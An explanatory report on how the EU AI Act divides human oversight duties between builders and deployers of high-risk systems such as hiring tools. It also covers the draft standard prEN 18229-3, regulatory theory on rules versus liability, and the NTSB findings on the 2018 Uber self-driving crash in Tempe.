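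Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the second ability makes Article 14 the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that builders will treat this requirement as a duty to notify and just add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a builder cannot know whether it has met that standard without checking whether its warning works.

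They also point out a perverse incentive. The article mentions the error of trusting the machine too much but not the error of trusting it too little, so a builder might protect itself by designing a tool that encourages recruiters to overrule it. The retailer would then bear the consequences of bad overrides, and some applicants would lose a fair chance at the job.

The builder must also write instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the required contents, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and information that helps the deployer interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Point (d) of the list adds the human oversight measures from Article 14, so the 50 rejected applications belong in the retailer's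 manual.

### What the deployer must do

The deployer's duties are on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and four paragraphs matter most for oversight.

Under paragraph 1, the retailer must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the tool according to the instructions. Under paragraph 2, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under paragraph 3, it may decide how to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures the builder has indicated, and its other legal duties still apply. For hiring, these include duties under employment and discrimination law.

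Paragraph 5 requires the retailer to monitor the tool's operation on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the builder or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

Other paragraphs support this work by requiring the retailer to make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The retailer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful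 to their rights. The retailer would depend on the builder for much of the answer, like the hospital facing the patient's family.

It is unclear how much paragraph 2 of Article 26 requires. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, a column for The Next Web, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies exactly who the human in the loop is or how to do the job, and observes that companies usually pick someone they already employ. Article 26 allows a retailer, for example, to appoint an existing recruiter who has the required training and authority, and it sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per application.

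The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to relax a different training rule. It replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning. Its drafters thought the old rule too burdensome, particularly for small companies. The retailer can therefore do less to train the cashier who uses a scheduling app, but must still train the recruiter who oversees the hiring tool.

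A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty in paragraph 5. The wording isn't limited to financial uses of AI, so it seems to cover a bank's hiring tool too, even though rules written for banking may contain little about how a bank ranks job applicants.

### Does the deployer have to carry out the builder's measures?

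If the retailer never arranges for anyone to read the 50 rejected applications, Gardhouse and colleagues would probably say that it has not broken the Act. They argue that builders must design for oversight and specify measures for deployers, but that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". In their view, the duty to follow the instructions does not clearly require deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms, and the duty to monitor means passively observing the system and suspending it if a risk arises. That leaves appointing competent people as the deployer's only explicit oversight duty. They find such limited duties hard to justify, since the deployer is closest to what the system does in the world.

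If they are right, the Act has a serious hole. A builder could satisfy Article 14 partly by specifying measures that its customers were free to ignore. But the wording points the other way when the articles are read together:

1. Article 14(3)(b) has the builder identify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to implement.
2. Article 13(3)(d) puts those measures in the instructions for use.
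3. Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to take steps to use the system in accordance with the instructions, "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6".
4. Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider".

A deployer that is free to organise how it implements a measure must still implement it. The retailer can choose which recruiter reads the 50 applications and on which day, but it can't choose to leave them unread. Gardhouse and colleagues cite paragraph 3 when discussing competent staff, but their discussion of oversight doesn't address its wording on the freedom to organise.

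Article 27 supports the same reading. It requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe "the implementation of human oversight measures, according to the instructions for use", as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. That requirement would make little sense if implementation were optional. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A public hospital that uses an AI hiring tool to recruit nurses must therefore do the assessment, while an ordinary retailer using the same tool is exempt.

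Laux and Ruschemeier also read the Act as assigning development and design to the builder, and the organisational side of oversight to the deployer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same split and suggests that Article 26 could also oblige a deployer to plan how it will set a system's limits, watch the results and revise the limits. Both works describe the split in general terms, so the case against the retailer depends more on the text of Article 26 than on either of them.

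Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the deployer's duty may amount to little. Paragraph 1 requires only "appropriate" measures, so a shop with three vacancies could argue that reading 50 rejected applications a week is excessive. The duties to follow the instructions and to monitor the system also depend on what the builder has written. If the builder writes only that a suitable person should review the results, the retailer has hardly anything specific to implement. A builder keen to sell has a reason to write undemanding instructions, while one that fears a fine has a reason to tell the customer to verify everything, as in the contract with the small clinic. The requirement that measures be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer" limits the second tactic, though someone would have to enforce it.

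Even if deployers must follow the builder's instructions, Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act's division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. Only the builder has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They think the words "competence, training" and "support" in Article 26(2) can plausibly be read together with Article 14, which would give deployers a duty to raise awareness as well. That reading seems sensible, but it would leave open whether the retailer must cut a recruiter's caseload, which may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

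### When the deployer becomes the builder

A deployer can also acquire the builder's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which this happens.

A recruitment agency that puts its own name on a high-risk tool already on the market becomes its legal builder, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. A retailer also becomes the legal builder if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Retraining an applicant-ranking model on the retailer's own past hires might count as such a modification. The same applies if the retailer gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants.

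In the third case the retailer must now make sure that the system's design permits effective oversight, which it may be unable to do because another company controls the chatbot's model and perhaps its interface. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the original builder to help the new one, even though it is no longer the legal builder of that specific system. Since the Omnibus, that help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where relevant.

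The original builder is exempt from cooperating if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignores such a term could therefore end up with all of the builder's duties without any help from the builder. The exemption gives the retailer a strong reason to buy a tool made for hiring, and the chatbot company an easy way to avoid responsibility for a use it didn't want.

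The tool's builder may also lack information. Many hiring tools could run on a large language model that the builder gets from another company, a case that Punzi and colleagues chose to study because it is the hardest. The builder must show that the whole system complies, but the supplier may keep the model's workings commercially secret, and even an openly available model can be too complex to inspect usefully. The retailer's recruiters may then struggle to oversee a tool that its own builder does not fully understand. Article 25(4) requires the builder and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

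### Who holds each of the six jobs

| Job | Main provisions | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which outputs need a human | 14(3), 13(3)(d), 26(3) | Builder specifies; deployer organises the details |
| Build the controls | 14(1), 14(3)(a), 14(4) | Builder |
| Choose, train and empower the overseer | 26(2) | Deployer, using the builder's information |
| Run the reviews | 26(1), 26(3), 26(5) | Deployer |
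| Check whether the reviews catch errors | 14(1) and 26(5), indirectly | Nobody clearly |
| Set and enforce a minimum | 14, 26, 99 | Legislator and national authorities |

Nobody clearly holds the fifth job. The builder has to design for effective oversight, and could test its tool on volunteer recruiters before selling it, but that test would not show how the retailer's own recruiters perform after reading CVs for six hours. The retailer has to monitor "the operation of the high-risk AI system", which most naturally means the software and not the people checking it. Its logs might show that a recruiter approved 100 names in four minutes. Article 26 requires the retailer to keep those logs, but does not expressly require anyone to look for such patterns.

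A public authority is poorly placed to fill the gap. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires a capability, but an outsider can observe only procedure, such as whether someone assigned an overseer and provided training. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. An inspector who checked only the clinicians' qualifications would have had no reason to expect so many of these errors.

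Proving the failure in a particular case is harder still. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake unaided. Rerunning the decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions, what the overseers had learned about the bias, and the time stamps on their decisions.

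There may also be no agreed right answer to check against. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. A builder states that its tool selects each group at no less than 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75,

which is below the builder's threshold. The recruiter may nevertheless judge the selection fair, and one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal. Nor does the builder's threshold bind the recruiter, who has to protect the applicants' fundamental rights. EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on fixed ratios like this one. The builder, the retailer and a court could each apply a different test to the same shortlist.

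The builder could partly close the gap by making the check an oversight measure. If the builder's instructions for the system included planting test CVs with known faults and recording how many the recruiters caught, Article 26 would require the retailer to do this, on the reading defended above. The Act doesn't explicitly require builders to write such an instruction, and the technical standards that might require it are not yet finished.

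### Fines and dates

Article 99 sets the same maximum fine for builders that breach their duties and deployers that breach Article 26. According to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus extended this maximum to companies that withhold the cooperation or written agreements that Article 25 requires. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

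That difference could matter a lot for hiring tools. A retailer with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million. The start-up that built its hiring tool, with a turnover of 4 million, could be fined at most 120,000 euros, even if its design caused the problem at every customer. The fines put much less pressure on a small builder than on a large deployer, although the builder may be the only one able to fix the design. A large customer has good reason to demand better oversight tools in its contract.

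These fines are maximums, and authorities must consider the circumstances, including how responsible each party was given the precautions it took. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Article 27, on rights assessments, is not on the list of breaches subject to this ceiling, so penalties for skipping an assessment depend on national rules.

None of these duties applies to hiring tools yet. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national arrangements for supervision were late. The National Law Review reports that the starting date for the uses listed in Annex III, including employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as the hospital's diagnostic software if it counts as high-risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives 2 August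 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues give the same two dates, citing the Council of the EU's announcement.

According to Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Such a system must still comply by 2 August 2030 if a public authority uses it. A private retailer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore keep using it indefinitely without these oversight duties, as long as its design never changes significantly.

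## Europe's draft standard on human oversight: one rule for every sector

The AI Act requires builders to make "effective" oversight possible, but it sets no caseload, time limit or error rate to distinguish effective oversight from, say, a recruiter clicking "approve" without review. The EU has left such details to technical standards. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, and it has to work for hospitals, employers, banks and border posts. That makes it a good test of whether a general regulator, whose rules cover many sectors, can settle how people should oversee AI.

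### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission requests the standard, and private standards organisations write it. For the AI Act, a joint committee of two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, does much of the work. Their members are national bodies such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain.

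Harmonised standards are voluntary, but following one brings a legal benefit. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to it is presumed under Article 40 of the Act to meet the requirements the standard covers. A builder that doesn't follow the standard must show by other means that people can oversee its product effectively. The European Ombudsman notes that before citing a standard, the Commission must verify that it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. In effect, the role of general regulator is split between private experts, who write the rule, and a public body, which decides whether it gets legal force.

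The standards bodies missed their deadline of August 2025, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that followed in October. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Normally a draft goes out for public comment (the "enquiry") and then to a formal vote. Under the new measures, a draft that passes the enquiry skips the vote, and any comments are left for the next version.

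Human oversight was originally part of the same draft as logging and transparency, and later became a separate document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the end of the German enquiry. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a related quality management standard as published and the oversight standard as still under development.

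The enquiry is the main chance for a hospital or an employer to tell the drafters that a clause will not work on its premises. If the shortcut applies to the oversight draft, builders may spend a year or more designing products around a clause that critics have already shown to be wrong.

### A method instead of numbers

According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight of AI systems. It is "not specific to any particular sector" and is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Under the Act, those organisations are the builders. A hospital that only uses the software is not the draft's main audience, although it employs the radiologists.

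The contents list that DIN publishes shows how the drafters tried to cover every sector in about thirty pages. No chapter deals with medicine, hiring or credit. Instead, the headings follow the order in which a builder would work. It identifies risk scenarios, establishes a reaction timeframe, and selects and documents measures. The measures come in three kinds:

- retrospective review, where a person examines outputs after the event;
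- alert-triggered intervention, where a warning calls a person in;
- continuous monitoring, where a person watches the system as it runs.

The reaction timeframe presumably narrows the choice. If the hiring tool queues its rejection emails at noon and sends them at six, a recruiter has six hours to act on an alert. If it sends them at once, an alert comes too late, and the builder has to add a delay or accept that a person can only repair the damage. One heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and another covers overload and conflict.

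A regulator that supervised only hospitals could go further and set the answers itself. The right-hand column of this table gives invented examples of such rules.

| Heading in the draft | What a hospital regulator could write instead |
|---|---|
| Identification of risk scenarios | Every supplier must plan for missed bleeds and for false alarms |
| Reaction timeframe | A radiologist opens every head scan within 60 minutes, whatever its rank |
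| Retrospective review measures | A senior radiologist rereads 5 percent of low-ranked scans each month |
| Overload and conflict | No radiologist reads more than six head scans an hour |
| Conditions for deployer-implemented measures | Only hospitals with a radiologist on duty at night may use the ranking |

The final row covers the builder's option of leaving a measure to its customer. The draft has a section on the conditions for doing this, followed by one on "limitations on residual risk". Together they could stop a builder from shipping a poor display and telling the customer to verify everything, which the Act restrains only with the word "appropriate".

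The draft also has a heading on testing for automation bias. This could help with checking whether overseers catch errors, which the Act makes nobody's specific job. But the heading shares a single page with the one on awareness of the bias, and a builder's test before the sale reveals little about conditions on the ward, so it probably meets only part of the need.

### Facts that only the site has

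The main argument against a general regulator is that it wouldn't know enough about each workplace. Setting a caseload requires knowing how long a proper review takes. A recruiter might need three minutes to review a CV, while a radiologist might need ten to compare a head scan with earlier images. A cap of 15 cases an hour allows four minutes each, which is enough for the recruiter but not for the radiologist. The choice of reviewer depends on the deployer's staff and their experience, and the time limit depends on when an output takes effect, which the deployer often decides. All of this changes when staff leave or the winter flu season begins.

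A regulator could ask for these facts, but it would have to ask every site repeatedly, and sites that wanted a lenient rule would have a reason to slant their answers.

A uniform rule can cost more than it saves, as an invented example shows. A catering agency uses a hiring tool to pick staff for single evening shifts, and one recruiter already checks its choices. Out of 10,000 applications a year, 200 still end in a wrong rejection. Each one costs the applicant about 50 euros, because most find another shift that week, so the total harm is 10,000 euros a year. A regulator that has studied the hospital from the earlier example then requires a second reviewer everywhere. The reviewer costs the agency 250,000 euros a year and catches half the errors, which saves applicants 5,000 euros, so the rule wastes 245,000 euros a year at this one site.

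A second reviewer who prevents 100 errors for 250,000 euros is worth having only if the average error does at least

250,000 ÷ 100 = 2,500 euros

of harm. The hospital's errors, at 5,000 euros each, are well above that line. The agency's are far below it.

Before the builder added its display, the second reviewer brought the hospital a net gain of 250,000 euros a year. A regulator that imposed the reviewer on both sites would therefore achieve a combined gain of 5,000 euros, against 250,000 for one that could tell them apart. If a regulator knew only that some fraction *q* of its sites resembled the hospital and that the rest resembled the agency, the mandate would pay when

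250,000 × *q* > 245,000 × (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to exceed about 49.5 percent.

The 50 euros is the least reliable figure here. If the 200 wrong rejections fall on 20 people, or mostly on applicants with foreign names, the harm is greater than the sum of the lost evenings, and the agency's own accounts won't show it. Knowing the site helps more in judging costs and working conditions than in judging harm to rejected applicants.

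Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the Act, the Commission must illustrate the classification rules with practical examples, and it issued draft guidelines on the rules in 2026. However, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants probably does. If so, the catering agency's system would be high-risk, however small the stakes of each decision.

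The agency would fare much better if the standard set a method rather than a number. Retrospective review might then be enough. A recruiter who spent two hours a month checking a sample of rejections, at 40 euros an hour, would cost 960 euros a year. If the review led to a correction that removed a fifth of the errors, it would save 2,000 euros.

But the draft makes the builder responsible for the method, and a builder with 500 customers doesn't know much more about the agency's evenings than a regulator does. The builder can write "review a sample of rejections" into the instructions for use, and perhaps explain how to choose the sample size, but the agency still has to set the actual number.

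### Shavell's criteria

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, treated the knowledge argument as one of four considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Together they determine when society should control a risk through rules set in advance, and when it should make people pay for the harm afterwards. The table applies all four to a hiring tool.

| Consideration | Which it favours | The hiring tool |
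|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it | Usually liability, because private parties know their own activity | The employer knows its staffing and caseload; the builder knows the model |
| Whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it | Regulation, if they could not | A small start-up could harm applicants at hundreds of employers at once |
| Whether those who cause harm might escape a lawsuit | Regulation, if they might | Rejected applicants rarely learn why, and each has lost too little to sue |
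| What each approach costs to run | Usually liability, because courts deal only with actual harm | Inspecting every employer would cost a lot; inspecting one builder would not |

The chance that a company will escape a lawsuit is a serious concern with AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting their rights, and that they cannot see why an opaque system produced a given result. A job applicant who does not know that software rejected them cannot threaten the employer with a claim, so the employer has little reason to fear one. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on liability alone for oversight of hiring tools, even though employers know more than regulators about their own recruiters.

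Shavell expected regulation and liability to work best together. In a formal model from the same year, the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each party is, and some parties that cause harm are never sued or cannot pay. Under these conditions, combining the two generally works better than using either alone. The regulator sets a lower minimum standard than it would without liability, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous parties to exceed it.

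For human oversight, such a minimum would consist of precautions that are worth having almost everywhere, and these are mostly the builder's responsibility. An uncertainty display that costs 300,000 euros a year and prevents 40 percent of the harm would save the catering agency 4,000 euros. The display isn't worth it for the agency if 50 customers share the cost, at 6,000 euros each, but it is if 500 do, at 600 euros each. A second reviewer doesn't get cheaper as customers are added, because each site has to hire its own. A general standard that concentrates on builders, as prEN 18229-3 does, is therefore easier to justify than one that tried to set staffing requirements.

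### When companies write their own test

Just Security's June 2026 article *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that, without a public standard, deciding what "effective" human oversight means falls to the builders, because they are closest to the systems and have the strongest incentive to produce a workable definition. A builder that certifies its own product writes down what it regards as adequate human review. If somebody later sues the builder, a court may find no other benchmark to judge it by.

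The article's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score benefit claims for fraud risk, and it wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Parents with immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. According to Just Security, no published standard defined an acceptable error rate or adequate human review, so nothing outside the authority forced a correction as the harm grew.

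The case is a strong argument against leaving oversight to the organisation that knows the site. The tax authority knew its caseworkers, caseload and claimants' files, and could have found its errors, but no outside standard compelled it to look.

It is less clear that a standard like prEN 18229-3 would have stopped the scandal. Just Security's test for a rule is whether a regulator can use it to measure a company against something other than the company's own choices. Parts of the draft would probably pass. An inspector can check whether an official can disregard, override and reverse an output, since the draft has a heading for each. The parts about risk scenarios and reaction times do less well, because the company chooses the scenarios and makes the estimates. A tax authority that regarded missed fraud as its main risk could have followed the whole method without asking how many honest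 families it was accusing. A general method does not set an acceptable rate of false accusations, because that rate is specific to one field.

The same numerical threshold can sometimes work in different sectors. Just Security cites the 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring tests, which set out how to compare the pass rates of different groups and what gap counts as a problem. The 80 percent ratio that the builder used in the shortlist example comes from these guidelines. It works for both a bank and a restaurant because anyone with the records can count who applied and who got through. Errors that nobody noticed are harder to count because they leave no record.

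AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, published a non-binding guide to Article 14 for use until the standard is ready. It illustrates the same set of measures with two invented systems, one that grants public aid automatically and a smart insulin pump. Worked examples like these are an easy way for a general regulator to bring in some knowledge of a field, though AESIA warns readers not to treat them as specifications.

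### Requiring a process and auditing it

A regulator that doesn't know the right caseload can require the site to find out. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call this approach management-based regulation in their 2003 article of that name, which compares it with two alternatives. A regulator can prescribe a particular technology or action, which works when the regulated sites are much alike. It can also set a target for results and let each site choose how to meet it, which works when the regulator can measure the results at a reasonable cost. If the sites differ and the results are hard to measure, it may be better to make each site analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. The regulator then inspects the planning.

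Food safety is one of their examples. Under the HACCP system, a food processor identifies where contamination could enter its process, sets limits at those points (such as a cooking temperature), monitors them and keeps records. The inspector therefore does not need to know the best way to run each fish cannery.

Human oversight fits the same description, because sites vary widely, from scanner rooms to catering agencies, and missed errors are hard to measure. The draft's sequence of scenarios, timeframes and documented measures also resembles a HACCP plan. But HACCP binds the company that prepares the food, the equivalent of an AI system's deployer, whereas the draft is mainly for the system's builder.

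The usual danger is that a site writes an excellent plan and doesn't follow it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that checklists are a reasonable way to verify documentation, but that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective. An audit that checks only documents would miss what happens in practice, as would an inspector who looks only at clinicians' qualifications.

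An auditor could instead require the site to plant known errors among its ordinary cases, at its ordinary caseload, and report how many its reviewers caught. If radiologists caught 20 out of 50, the hospital would have to change something and test again, but the regulator wouldn't need to know which remedy suits that ward.

Catching 20 of 50 planted cases is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 26 to 54 percent, so a small site would need to plant many cases or pool its results with others. Someone must still decide whether 40 percent is good enough. That depends on what a missed error does to a person, so the decision should be made by someone who knows the field and answers to the public.

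In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for this knowledge. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm of its choice. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed. One firm might specialise in radiology and another in recruitment. A firm that supervised 200 hospitals could pool their planted errors, which would largely solve the problem of small samples.

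Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, much as bond issuers could shop around for a favourable credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes. Under their proposal, the government needs to know less about each site, but before allowing such a market for oversight, it still needs a trustworthy measure of how many errors reviewers catch.

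### Two people for a face match

The Act itself contains one rule as specific as any a sector regulator might write. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to pick out wanted people in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A general lawmaker could write this rule without visiting any of the sites because the task hardly varies. Wherever the camera is, somebody has to judge whether two images show the same person. The check is usually short, and a mistake can get the wrong person arrested. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the sites are similar enough for the law to prescribe the action.

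The word "separately" is essential. Imagine that each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If they judge independently, both confirm

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04,

or 4 percent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and simply follows it half the time, the figure is

0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.12,

or 12 percent. The second salary then buys much less protection. The draft standard devotes its most specific section to these systems, with headings on the technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs, on the independence of reviewers and on their competence. In practice, the builder could lock the result until two people had entered their answers without seeing each other's.

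According to the text in AESIA's guide, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force might therefore be free to provide one reviewer, while a stadium that scans for banned fans would have to provide two. A border post with long queues may have good reason to use this exception. But some of the evidence of poor checking comes from police use, including the London officers in Green's review who accepted too many false matches.

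### Regulators who doubt the reviewer

Financial regulators know their sector far better than the drafters of a general standard can, and some of them still don't want to prescribe a reviewer for each output. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a May 2026 Risk.net article, cites officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. They think human checks on individual outputs are inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. In their view, a financial firm should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process in which it uses the technology, as it would have done before the technology arrived.

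The FSB published a consultation report along similar lines in June 2026. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, one of its recommended practices describes six models of oversight. For AI agents, it favours having people set limits on what the system may do, because approving decisions one at a time does not scale. The institution stays accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference that month that a human in the loop for every action of an agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

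These officials are unexpected supporters of the knowledge argument. If a regulator that specialises in banks prefers to let the bank choose its reviewers, there is reason to hesitate before making that choice in a standard for all sectors. Their solution may not work outside banking, though. A large bank has risk managers, auditors and supervisors who visit regularly and can punish it, so somebody will check that it follows the instruction to "own the whole process", whereas nobody visits the catering agency. The FSB's recommendations are also not binding, even on banks.

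The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights has less confidence in deployers. Its report, published in September 2026 after an inquiry of more than a year, was sceptical of both human oversight and existing regulation. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A standard for builders can provide some of the information and the button, but the employer has to give the permission.

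The committee described regulation as patchy, with many bodies dealing with some of the harms and none coordinating them. It also examined regulators' limited resources and technical expertise. Computer Weekly reports that the communications, data protection and equality regulators told the committee they can act only on particular uses of AI once organisations deploy it. They cannot approve or refuse a new product beforehand.

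*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the committee's proposals for a new law and a new AI regulator. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone supplied or deployed them. Everyone in the supply chain would have a duty of due diligence that varied with their role. The law would state broad principles and leave the details to codes of practice, because a regulator can update a code faster than Parliament can amend a statute.

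Approval before sale would suit the parts of oversight that are the same at every site, such as the display and the stop control. It would reveal little about a recruiter's caseload, which the employer can change the week after the approval. The duties that vary by role are more promising, provided they leave staffing to the deployer. The committee mainly objects that powerful developers pass liability on to deployers who often cannot spot or prevent the harm. That is a good reason to give developers more duties, but the catering agency would still be the only one able to decide who reads its rejected applications. The deadline for the government's reply has passed, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government has made no commitments.

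## Uber's test car in Tempe: one company in both roles

When Uber tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, it had both a deployer's knowledge of the site and a builder's control over the system. Its Advanced Technologies Group wrote the driving software, fitted it to Volvo XC90 cars, chose the routes, and hired and trained the people behind the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Her death was the first involving a self-driving test car.

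The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate anyone, obtained the car's sensor data and video of its driver. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of a test route, travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

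| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
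| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes the wheel | Steers left, at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

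Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second wait because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software held off for a second so that it could recheck the hazard or the driver could take over. It did not alert the driver when the wait began. After the wait, it braked hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely, not just to soften the impact. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

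Volvo had built its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking into the car, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are a best case, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy also suggested that Volvo's system would have helped.

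Volvo's system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Late recognition was therefore only part of the problem, because Uber's software then waited for a human to respond instead of braking.

### Cause and contributing factors

Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down at the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

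The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed all three contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

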